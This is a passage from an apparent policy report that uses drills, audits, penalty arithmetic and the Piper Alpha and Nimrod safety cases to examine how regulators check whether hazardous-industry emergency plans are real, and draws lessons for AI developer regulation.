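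Results appear better in real incidents. Of 31 incidents that the Coast Guard reviewed between June 2018 and January 2020, 29 met its requirements. One showed a deficiency, which the company corrected in its plan, and one was still under investigation. A response met the requirements if the companies named in the plan arrived within the planned time. Officials said the review did not cover whether the companies' work helped once they arrived.

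The car carrier Golden Ray capsized off Georgia in September 2019. A fire broke out on board within about five hours, but a vessel able to fight it took 31 hours to arrive. The owner later rejected the wreck-removal plan offered by the salvage company named in its filing, and the Coast Guard let the owner hire another company. GAO recommended that the Coast Guard learn more from such incidents. The Coast Guard updated its policy in response in March 2025, and GAO now counts the recommendation as implemented.

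Pipeline regulators had even less time for each plan. In July 2010 an Enbridge pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled more than 840,000 gallons of heavy crude oil. The federal pipeline agency had approved Enbridge's response plan, but it had the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees for about 450 plans. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2012 that the plan didn't provide adequately for a worst-case spill, and that a thorough review would have led the agency to reject it. A better plan would not have prevented all the damage, because Enbridge's control room took more than 17 hours to realise that the pipe had burst. But the plan was supposed to ensure that enough trained people with suitable equipment would be available, and Enbridge hadn't made sure of this.

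### Nursing homes after hurricanes

American nursing homes offer a rare comparison between official compliance and what happens in a disaster, because the same inspectors visit nearly all of them and hurricanes later hit some. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness and Response During Recent Hurricanes* (2006) found that 94% of homes met the federal standard for emergency plans in 2004 and 2005, and 80% met the standard for training. The inspections covered 16,125 homes, according to MDedge, a medical news service.

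The Inspector General then chose 20 homes in five Gulf states that had been through one of four hurricanes. All 20 had plans that met federal requirements at their latest inspection, but all ran into problems. Thirteen evacuated, and administrators at five said the residents' health had suffered, with effects including dehydration, depression and torn skin. Bus companies didn't honour their contracts, journeys took far longer than expected, and some of the places that had agreed to take residents were unavailable or unready.

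The approved plans had large gaps:

| Missing from the plan | Homes, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Information about residents' particular needs | 15 |
| Instructions for returning after an evacuation | 11 |
| Guidance on whether to evacuate or stay | 9 |
| Instructions for evacuating to another site | 6 |

The missing guidance on whether to leave was especially serious because leaving was also dangerous. The homes that stayed had fewer problems, although they had trouble keeping staff and supplies. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the homes that stayed may have faced milder conditions.

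The Inspector General's study shows that a nursing home could satisfy an inspector without having decided where its residents would go. It doesn't establish a 100% failure rate for these plans, because almost any home will have some kind of problem in a hurricane, however well it prepares, and the Inspector General picked the homes for variety, not at random. The study also can't show whether compliance helped, because all 20 homes had compliant plans and there were no noncompliant homes to compare them with.

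The government responded with checklists. The HHS Office of Inspector General then did another review, covering disasters between 2007 and 2010, and published it in 2012 as *Gaps Continue To Exist in Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness and Response*. By then 92% of homes met the planning standard and 72% met the training standard, according to HeraldNet's *Big gaps found in nursing homes' disaster plans*. Investigators visited 24 of 210 homes that floods, hurricanes or wildfires had substantially affected. Despite the checklists, they again found unreliable transport contracts and poor links with local emergency managers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*.

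Federal officials strengthened the emergency preparedness rules for nursing homes in 2017. Four years later, seven Louisiana nursing homes evacuated to one temporary shelter before Hurricane Ida, and state officials confirmed five deaths there. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness* cites such deaths as a reason to question how well state inspections work.

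A later survey of nursing homes in high-risk areas gives a rough idea of how much inspections miss. *OIG Report Highlights Emergency Preparedness Challenges for Nursing Homes*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, reports that 77% of homes that replied said at least one of 49 preparedness activities was a challenge, while 24% had received an official deficiency at their latest inspection. At least 53% therefore had a challenge and no deficiency. A "challenge" may be minor, and federal rules don't list the 49 activities, so this isn't the share of homes that would fail in a disaster.

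### Living wills

Bank regulators have been much more willing to reject plans. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to file resolution plans, which explain how the bank could go bankrupt without a government rescue or a wider panic. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. If both agencies find a plan "not credible" and the bank doesn't fix it, they can impose tougher capital requirements or restrict the bank's growth.

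In August 2014 the Fed and the FDIC told 11 large banks that their plans had serious faults, including unrealistic assumptions about how customers and other financial firms would behave. The FDIC judged all 11 plans not credible, but its judgement had no legal force because the Fed didn't join it. In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. Four of the five fixed the problems by the end of the year. Wells Fargo didn't, and the agencies limited its expansion until it did in 2017.

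These reviewers found real faults by reading the plans carefully, and they were able and willing to send plans back. A regulator that did the same with BP's plan would have noticed that it listed walruses among the wildlife of the Gulf of Mexico. But a bank can't rehearse its own bankruptcy, so even accepted plans had never faced anything like a real test until 2023.

Silicon Valley Bank sent the FDIC its first resolution plan in late 2022 and failed the following March. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day and were preparing to withdraw about $100 billion the next. Regulators closed the bank on a Friday morning with no buyer ready. Over the weekend the government promised to protect all the bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared runs on other banks. The FDIC did not agree a sale of most of the business until 26 March. Buyers need time to examine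 a bank's loans before an orderly sale, and this bank collapsed in about two days.

Credit Suisse had a more developed plan, prepared over years with the Swiss authorities. When the bank neared collapse that same month, the authorities set the plan aside and arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with state support. Switzerland's finance minister said afterwards that following the plan would have been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. Both could be right, since a plan can be workable even if no minister is willing to be the first to try it on a Sunday evening, a few hours before markets open.

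The people who had to start the plan preferred another option when the time came, which is a different failure from Alyeska's empty barge. A drill for officials might reveal this reluctance, though they will probably be more willing to start the plan when no real bank is involved.

US regulators have since begun asking for less narrative and more practical information. In 2024 the FDIC adopted stricter planning rules for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. In April 2025 it told these banks that their next filings could leave out the hypothetical failure scenario and should focus on what the FDIC would need to sell the bank quickly. Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports that change, since a list of assets that buyers could examine on Friday night would have been more useful than a well-written scenario. However, banks that no longer have to describe how they might fail may also stop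 looking for what could cause them to fail.

### What a test result can show

The counts below can't be averaged into one failure rate, because they measure different things.

| Test | Number tested | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear mock attacks to 1998 | 57 plants | Attackers won at 27 | Owners knew about the tests and prepared |
| Nuclear mock attacks, 2012 | At least 46 exercises | Attackers won 1 | Different unit of counting, and again with notice |
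| Real ship incidents, 2018–2020 | 31 | 29 met requirements | Ignores whether the response worked |
| Nursing homes in hurricanes, 2004–2005 | 20 | All had problems | Not a random sample, and problems varied in severity |
| Resolution plans, 2016 | 8 banks | Both agencies rejected 5 | A review of documents |

The way a regulator chooses and announces its tests can change the result enormously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 oil terminals are badly prepared. The bad ones fail a surprise drill 80% of the time and the others fail 10% of the time. If inspectors choose terminals at random, the expected failure rate is

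0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Inspectors often have a good idea which terminals are badly prepared. If half of those they choose are badly prepared, the failure rate rises to 45%. If they go back to choosing at random but give a month's notice, and the notice halves each terminal's chance of failing, the rate drops to 12%. The terminals are equally ready for a real spill in all three cases.

The offshore regulator, BSEE, chooses which companies to test partly by their past performance and history of incidents. This helps it find problems, but makes the results a poor estimate of how common those problems are. A regulator could pick some sites at random and others on suspicion, then publish the two failure rates separately. If the true failure rate were 24%, the estimate from 100 randomly assigned drills would usually be within about 8 percentage points of it, compared with about 19 points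 for 20 drills.

Frontier AI has too few large developers for a failure rate to be meaningful. An authority would do better to test each developer several times, in different ways, and look for faults that recur.

Real emergencies provide evidence that drills can't, because the responders aren't pretending and no planner chose the weather. But each emergency is a single case, and official inquiries usually follow the ones that went badly, so counting the disasters in which plans were useless would overstate how often plans fail. The Coast Guard's review of 31 incidents is less prone to this bias because it included successes as well as failures.

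### The price of surprise

Operators have reasonable objections to unannounced exercises. Boats and crews cost money, and a terminal may have to stop loading a tanker while its staff respond to a simulated spill. A nuclear plant must keep other guards on duty while their colleagues fight the mock attackers. People can also get hurt, particularly at night or in rough water, and some plans are too dangerous to rehearse in full. Moving frail nursing-home residents for practice, for example, could cause the kind of harm the plan is meant to prevent.

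Companies may also have to satisfy several agencies that each want their own drill. The Coast Guard tells its units to run joint exercises where they can, partly to reduce this burden. A company that fails because its contractor's crew was slow, as the two riverside facilities did, has less reason to call the result unfair. It named the contractor in its plan, and the response to a real spill would have gone just as badly.

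Some of the expense that operators object to is the cost of being ready. A night drill is only a nuisance for a company that already pays a crew to stand by at night, but it is very expensive for one that has only written down the crew's phone number, because that company must either hire the crew or fail the drill.

Regulators can keep much of the value of surprise for less money. They can announce the month of an exercise but not the day, or phone the emergency contacts without sending anyone out. They can also test one difficult step in full without carrying out the rest of the plan. An AI authority could place a harmless program in an ordinary cloud account, call the provider at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and ask it to find and suspend the account. No paying customer would lose service, and the authority would learn whether the provider could do this within two hours, as it promised in its plan.

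## What makes firms file plans they cannot or will not carry out?

A firm may fail to carry out its plan because it lacks the capacity or the intent. Suppose a cloud provider promised to suspend a thief's account within two hours, but the account is still running the next morning. The engineer on duty may not have known how to find it, which would be a lack of capacity. If she found it in ten minutes and a manager told her to leave it alone because it belonged to a big customer, the provider lacked the intent.

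Alyeska's barge was empty, so the company lacked the capacity to carry out its plan. The Swiss authorities could probably have used Credit Suisse's resolution plan, but preferred not to. Drills are good at revealing missing capacity but much worse at revealing whether anyone is willing to act, because a company that suspends a fake account in a drill gives up very little and may still be unwilling to suspend a real one.

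A company that never means to carry out its plan has no reason to pay for the equipment the plan calls for, so unwillingness can lead to inability. But a company can also fully intend to carry out its plan and be unable to, and a fine won't change its behaviour until somebody shows it what it lacks.

### Plans for show

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's official procedures and its daily work "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations need the approval of governments, investors and courts, which expect certain offices, policies and plans. Creating these wins approval whether or not they help anyone do the job, and following them exactly might even hinder the work. Managers therefore keep the official structure, let their staff work as before, and avoid looking too closely at the difference.

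An AI developer could file a plan it won't carry out even if nobody lies. Its policy team might write the response plan for the regulator while its on-call engineers follow their own instructions, which nobody has compared with the plan. Both teams may be competent, but the engineers won't respond to an incident the way the plan describes.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained why courts and regulators might accept a plan that a firm cannot or will not carry out. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and later work, she studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and lawyers and personnel managers recommended these as the way to comply. Judges gradually came to treat the offices and procedures as evidence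 of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had helped to set the standard that courts applied to them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents. If the first few frameworks each contain only two paragraphs about a crisis team, that may come to look normal. A developer accused of overstating its readiness could then argue that its statement was reasonable because its competitors had written much the same thing.

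Edelman's account explains how an empty grievance office or response plan can survive. It doesn't show how common empty ones are, or imply that every office or plan is useless.

### A promise without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, and one code covered emergency response.

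Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association didn't require outside checks and had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They tracked the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

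Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this stricter method had little data because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't speed up improvement than that it did harm.

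The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so companies were able to improve. The members' poor showing may reflect more careful reporting, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study didn't measure emergency preparedness, because accidents are too rare to show much about any one company.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a smokescreen. When every company has signed the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell the good ones from the bad. After an accident, a member could also argue that it had followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent. A registry that certified plans without testing them could give AI developers the same protection.

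Nuclear power companies also set up a body to regulate themselves after the Three Mile Island accident, and King and Lenox cite researchers who considered it highly successful. It may have worked better because it could hand its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which once shut down a plant. It also oversaw fewer companies, and they faced less competition.

The chemical industry eventually added some outside checking. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes need outside pressure and impartial checks on compliance.

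### When planning works

Some planning duties do seem to change how companies behave. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, use the title phrase for rules that require a company to plan towards a public goal but let it choose how to get there. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted such rules for pollution. Plants had to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk.

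Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested these rules using differences between states and data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. According to a US Environmental Protection Agency research summary, plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

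This is the best evidence here that a duty to plan can do some good, but the plants reported the releases themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution plans, warns that such programmes can raise or lower reported releases depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Pollution planning can also save a company money, which gives it a reason to carry out the plan even if no inspector ever comes. For example, a manager who reviews a production line may discover that the plant is letting solvent evaporate, and fixing the leak saves money every week. Emergency planning lacks this incentive, because a crew on standby for a stolen AI model has to be paid even though it may never have anything to do.

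*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Those that had were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

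Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on their promises. This is a problem for any regime that relies on filed promises, because these are the companies whose promises a regulator most needs. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters. But the researchers didn't assign plants to promise freely or under threat, so the plants that volunteered may already have been more conscientious.

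### Paying auditors to tell the truth

A regulator could also have outsiders check whether a plan is real. Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could close a factory that filed no audit, strike off an auditor who filed a false one, and stop an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row.

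In practice, factories could buy a favorable report. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one typically cost around 40,000. Auditors often made up the difference by skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four changes:

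- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

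Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles and that 73% were just below it. Engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Average pollution at those factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

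The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But auditors who earn a bonus and still depend on the factory for next year's work might behave differently from those in the experiment. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

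Better audits probably worked because factories had reason to fear them. Gujarat's regulator already imposed severe penalties but lacked reliable information about which factories deserved them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories at least once, and it saved its harshest penalties for those far over the limit.

Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors from 2028, an arrangement close to Gujarat's old one. A state could instead collect the fees, choose the auditors and repeat a sample of their checks. Choosing auditors at random would be harder, because only a few firms may know enough to audit a frontier developer, and some may want its consulting work. Officials could still repeat checks. If an auditor reports that a developer's emergency contact answers within ten minutes at night, an official can phone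 the same number a week later.

### How large a fine has to be

A little arithmetic shows why the chance of being caught matters so much. Let *c* be the yearly cost of being able to carry out a plan, *p* the yearly chance that the authority catches a company without that capacity, and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about money does better by filing the plan and building nothing unless

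p × F > c

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the capacity costs $20 million a year. Nobody tests the plan, so the gap can come to light only in an emergency, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. Even then, the state manages to prove the failure only half the time. The chance of being caught is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1% a year, and the penalty must exceed

$20 million / 0.01 = $2 billion

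On average, the company would go a hundred years without being caught and would save $2 billion. If an annual drill exposes the gap half the time, the company is caught after about two years and saves $40 million, so a penalty just above $40 million is enough to deter it.

| How the authority finds the gap | Chance of finding it each year | Penalty needed if capacity costs $20 million a year | Most that capacity could cost for a $1 million penalty to suffice |
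|---|---|---|---|
| Only in an emergency | 1% | $2 billion | $10,000 a year |
| A drill every three years | 17% | $120 million | $167,000 a year |
| A drill every year | 50% | $40 million | $500,000 a year |
| A perfect test every year | 100% | $20 million | $1 million a year |

The last column uses SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours. If each costs $250,000 a year, the team costs $1.25 million. Even if the state were certain to discover their absence every year, paying the maximum penalty for one violation would cost less than hiring them. California could seek more by proving several violations, but with an annual drill it would need to prove more than 40 at a time to deter a firm from cutting $20 million worth of capacity.

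Companies also have their own reasons to prepare. Suppose readiness would save a company $300 million of its own losses in an emergency. If the chance of an emergency is 2% a year, that saving is worth $6 million a year, so the penalty only has to make up the other $14 million. The necessary fine falls to $28 million with an annual drill and $1.4 billion without one. Mengesha argues that companies will still invest too little, because most of the benefit of being prepared goes to other people.

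Managers may also care about their reputations or want to do the right thing. The calculation poorly predicts how a conscientious company will behave, but a regulator can't assume that every company is conscientious.

Employees can make discovery more likely even without drills. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or handling critical safety incidents when they disclose violations or catastrophic risks, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. These staff are the most likely to know that a response team exists only on paper. If there were a 10% chance each year that one of them came forward with proof, the penalty needed without drills would fall from $2 billion to about $180 million.

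### Bonds, insurance and rewards

Under Mengesha's registry proposal, a company would post a bond and lose it if it ignored its own trigger. Unlike with a fine, the authority would already have the money, so the company couldn't avoid paying by going bankrupt or fighting the penalty for years.

But a company's triggers may be met only in a real emergency, as in the first row of the table, and the bond would then have to be $2 billion. If tying up money costs the company 5% a year, that bond would cost $100 million a year, five times as much as the capacity it is supposed to protect. Bonds are much more practical if the authority runs annual drills and a company that fails one also forfeits its bond. A $40 million bond would then be enough, at a cost of $2 million a year.

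A bond large enough to make a company prepare may still be too small to make it act. Suppose a developer earns $30 million a day from a model and has promised to withdraw it for ten days if a trigger condition is met. Keeping the promise would cost $300 million, so the developer would rather forfeit a $40 million bond. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) groups bonds with taxes and tradable permits as instruments that let firms decide how far to meet a goal based on what it costs them. That freedom makes sense for ordinary pollution but is worrying when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe.

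One answer is a bigger bond. Another is for the plan to authorise a cloud provider or a government official to suspend the model once the trigger is met, so that the response no longer depends on the developer's willingness to lose $300 million. The authority would have to decide who pays for a false alarm, because an official who bears none of the cost might suspend models too readily.

Insurance removes the reason to prepare if the insurer pays the penalty and charges every company the same premium. An insurer that tests its customers could instead charge unready companies more. With an annual drill and a $40 million penalty, it would expect to pay out about $20 million a year for each unready customer, so a premium that reflected this would restore the incentive to prepare. But insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and AI emergencies haven't produced many.

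The registry's rewards for better plans, such as lighter regulation, would encourage capacity only if a ready company were more likely than an unready one to win them. Suppose, as in the earlier example of filed plans, that 95% of capable companies can write an acceptable plan and so can 90% of incapable ones. Building capacity then raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, and the reward must be worth more than

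$20 million / 0.05 = $400 million a year

If the authority instead rewards companies for passing a drill, which 80% of capable companies and 20% of incapable ones can do, the figure falls to about $33 million. A reward for well-written plans would go mostly to companies that write well, whether or not they could carry out their plans.

Lighter regulation is a particularly risky reward for a high score. If a high-scoring company faces a drill every three years instead of every year, the penalty needed to keep it honest rises from $40 million to $120 million. Mengesha's plan to base the intensity of audits on each company's score has the same problem. An authority could avoid the worst of this problem by rewarding high scorers with contracts or computing power and testing them as often as anyone else.

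### Do harsh penalties make plans vaguer?

Companies can also avoid a penalty by promising less. A lawyer who learns that missing a two-hour deadline could cost $40 million will want to replace "within two hours" with "promptly" and "will suspend" with "may consider suspending". SB 53 creates some of this pressure because it penalises a developer for breaching its own framework, and a framework with no definite promises is hard to breach.

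Even a well-prepared company has reason to be cautious about what it promises. Suppose a ready company fails the drill 10% of the time through bad luck, while an unready one fails 50% of the time. Being ready then reduces the chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty has to rise to $50 million to make readiness worthwhile. The ready company can expect to lose $5 million a year through bad luck alone. It could avoid much of this loss by promising to respond in eight hours when its staff can usually respond in two.

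This is a serious objection to large fines for broken promises, but removing the fines wouldn't necessarily make plans clearer. Responsible Care had no fines, and its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. According to Mengesha, companies also keep plans vague to preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and because executives dislike triggers that limit their discretion.

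The authority can remove most of the benefit of vague drafting by writing the standard itself. The US Coast Guard's drills require floating barriers within an hour, regardless of how an oil company words its plan. An AI authority could likewise set a time limit for suspending an account and penalise companies for missing that limit, but not a more ambitious target of their own. It could also reject any plan that left out a trigger, a responsible person or a list of resources.

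The authority may not know what time limit is reasonable for a new kind of emergency. It could run drills without penalties for a year, then set the limit based on what several companies can do. Companies might perform badly on purpose to get an easier limit, although their engineers would find it hard to justify taking all night over a simple task such as suspending one account.

The authority could also waive the penalty for a company that reports a gap before a drill finds it. This would encourage honest filings and fit Short and Toffel's finding that close surveillance works better alongside commitments that companies make without an explicit threat. But the waiver would need a deadline for fixing the gap, because otherwise a company could report the same missing night shift every year and save $20 million in penalties each time.

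## What have safety cases shown in other hazardous industries?

An authority that doesn't know enough to set a good standard can instead require the company to make a safety case, an argument that its system is acceptably safe, and refuse permission if the argument isn't good enough. Britain regulates offshore oil platforms this way, and its regulator has used safety cases to get some dangers fixed. But Britain's Ministry of Defence spent nearly four years on a safety case that left a fatal hazard unresolved.

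### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. The company offers evidence, such as test results, calculations and maintenance records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. In a long case, engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones and often draw them as a tree. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

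Suppose the owner of a floating drilling rig claims that the crew could reach the stern lifeboats during a fire. The owner argues that the escape route would stay cool long enough, and offers heat calculations and a timed walk as evidence. The regulator might reply that the calculations assume a small fire, or that the walk took place in daylight with no smoke. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that HSE questioned lifeboat access on one such rig and that the owner agreed to add heat protection along the route.

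A compliance report on the same rig would show that the owner had carried out each duty on a list. It might show that the rig has enough lifeboats, that an engineer inspected them in March, and that the crew has been trained. A rig could meet all of these requirements and still have an escape route that would be too hot to use.

| | Compliance report | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A list of duties | A claim about one system |
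| What the company shows | It did everything on the list | The evidence makes the claim believable |
| What the regulator examines | Records | The reasoning, the evidence and the system itself |
| How it can mislead | The list leaves out the danger | The writer argues for a conclusion reached beforehand |

Compliance reports are easier to check than safety cases and leave less room for clever writing. They work well for dangers that the regulator already understands, such as a missing lifeboat. Britain uses both offshore. In 1995 it added specific rules on fire, explosion and emergency response, and some managers complained that these would weaken the safety case by bringing back prescriptive regulation.

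A safety case with many steps can also be weaker than it looks. If the main claim depends on ten smaller ones, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In practice the claims are rarely independent, and the 95% is a guess. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of them would give practitioners trustworthy results, so the regulator still has to use judgement.

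### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for checking and put a metal disc in its place. The next shift didn't know this and started the pump, which leaked gas. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed poor communication between shifts and failures in the permit-to-work system, which is meant to show what equipment is out of use (The Press and Journal, *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*).

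Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the operator, Occidental, had been successfully prosecuted for some of them. But the energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen thought the inspections paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety (Hansard, 1990). An inspector who spends a day looking for corroded pipes may never find out that the day shift doesn't tell the night shift about missing valves.

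Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The main one was that each operator should write a safety case and a regulator should keep reviewing it. He also wanted a single offshore regulator, and Barrell (1992) describes the plan for a division of HSE with its own specialist inspectors.

The new regulations took effect in 1993. A safety case had to show that the company had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation without a case that HSE had accepted. A BP manager quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* warned that failing to satisfy the regulator could mean a shutdown with enormous commercial consequences.

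HSE received 216 safety cases for existing installations by the first deadline. When its assessors had a serious concern, they sent the company an "issue note". By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance.

Around 10% of the notes in a limited sample led to a tangible safety improvement. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the rest ended when the company supplied more information. Some of the changes were substantial. One floating platform had six mooring lines replaced. The owner of a drilling rig couldn't show that the risks to the crew were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in British waters.

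HSE also thought the prospect of a thorough review made companies find and fix problems before submitting. This effect is plausible and could be larger than that of the notes, but nobody measured it.

No company had yet appealed against a refusal. HSE normally let companies correct a case before it made a decision, so a lack of refusals doesn't prove that its assessors were lenient. But HSE had to decide on every existing installation by the end of 1995. It also used the number of acceptances as a main measure of how well the regime was working, which gave it a reason to accept cases.

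### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that British manufacturers developed in the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

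The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed about 18 months earlier. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts from *The Nimrod Review* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

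The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "Open" and about 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. One of these unresolved hazards, H73, destroyed XV230. The safety case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in an area where fuel lines ran close to very hot pipes.

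The danger was therefore on the list, and a careful reader could have seen that the work wasn't finished. But the handover gave a misleading picture of how much BAE Systems had completed, and officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint presentation. The Review held BAE Systems substantially responsible for the failure.

Haddon-Cave thought the safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the case therefore treated the work as filling in forms. Alyeska's managers had drawn similar comfort from thousands of uneventful oil shipments. But the Nimrod fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*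 treats the rupture as a missed warning.

Over those 30 years, engineers had also modified the aircraft, the air force had begun using it more heavily, and the ministry had kept postponing its retirement. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for older military aircraft often relied on decades-old design papers and ignored wear and deterioration. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, were best placed to correct this, but they had no part in writing the aircraft's safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

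In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Consultants padded the cases to justify their invoices and to add what he called a "thud factor", and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Some had never seen the aircraft they were writing about. Auditors checked that people had followed the process, not that the case was any good.

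Before 2009, Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases while investigating the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A railway inspector told him that hiring outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a case was adequate. A safety case can therefore become a long report that shows only that the company has met the requirement to write one.

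The safety case was one of seven factors Haddon-Cave blamed for the loss of XV230, along with poor design, maintenance problems and budget cuts. A better safety case might have prevented the accident, but the existing one didn't cause the leak. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he recommended that the ministry keep them.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

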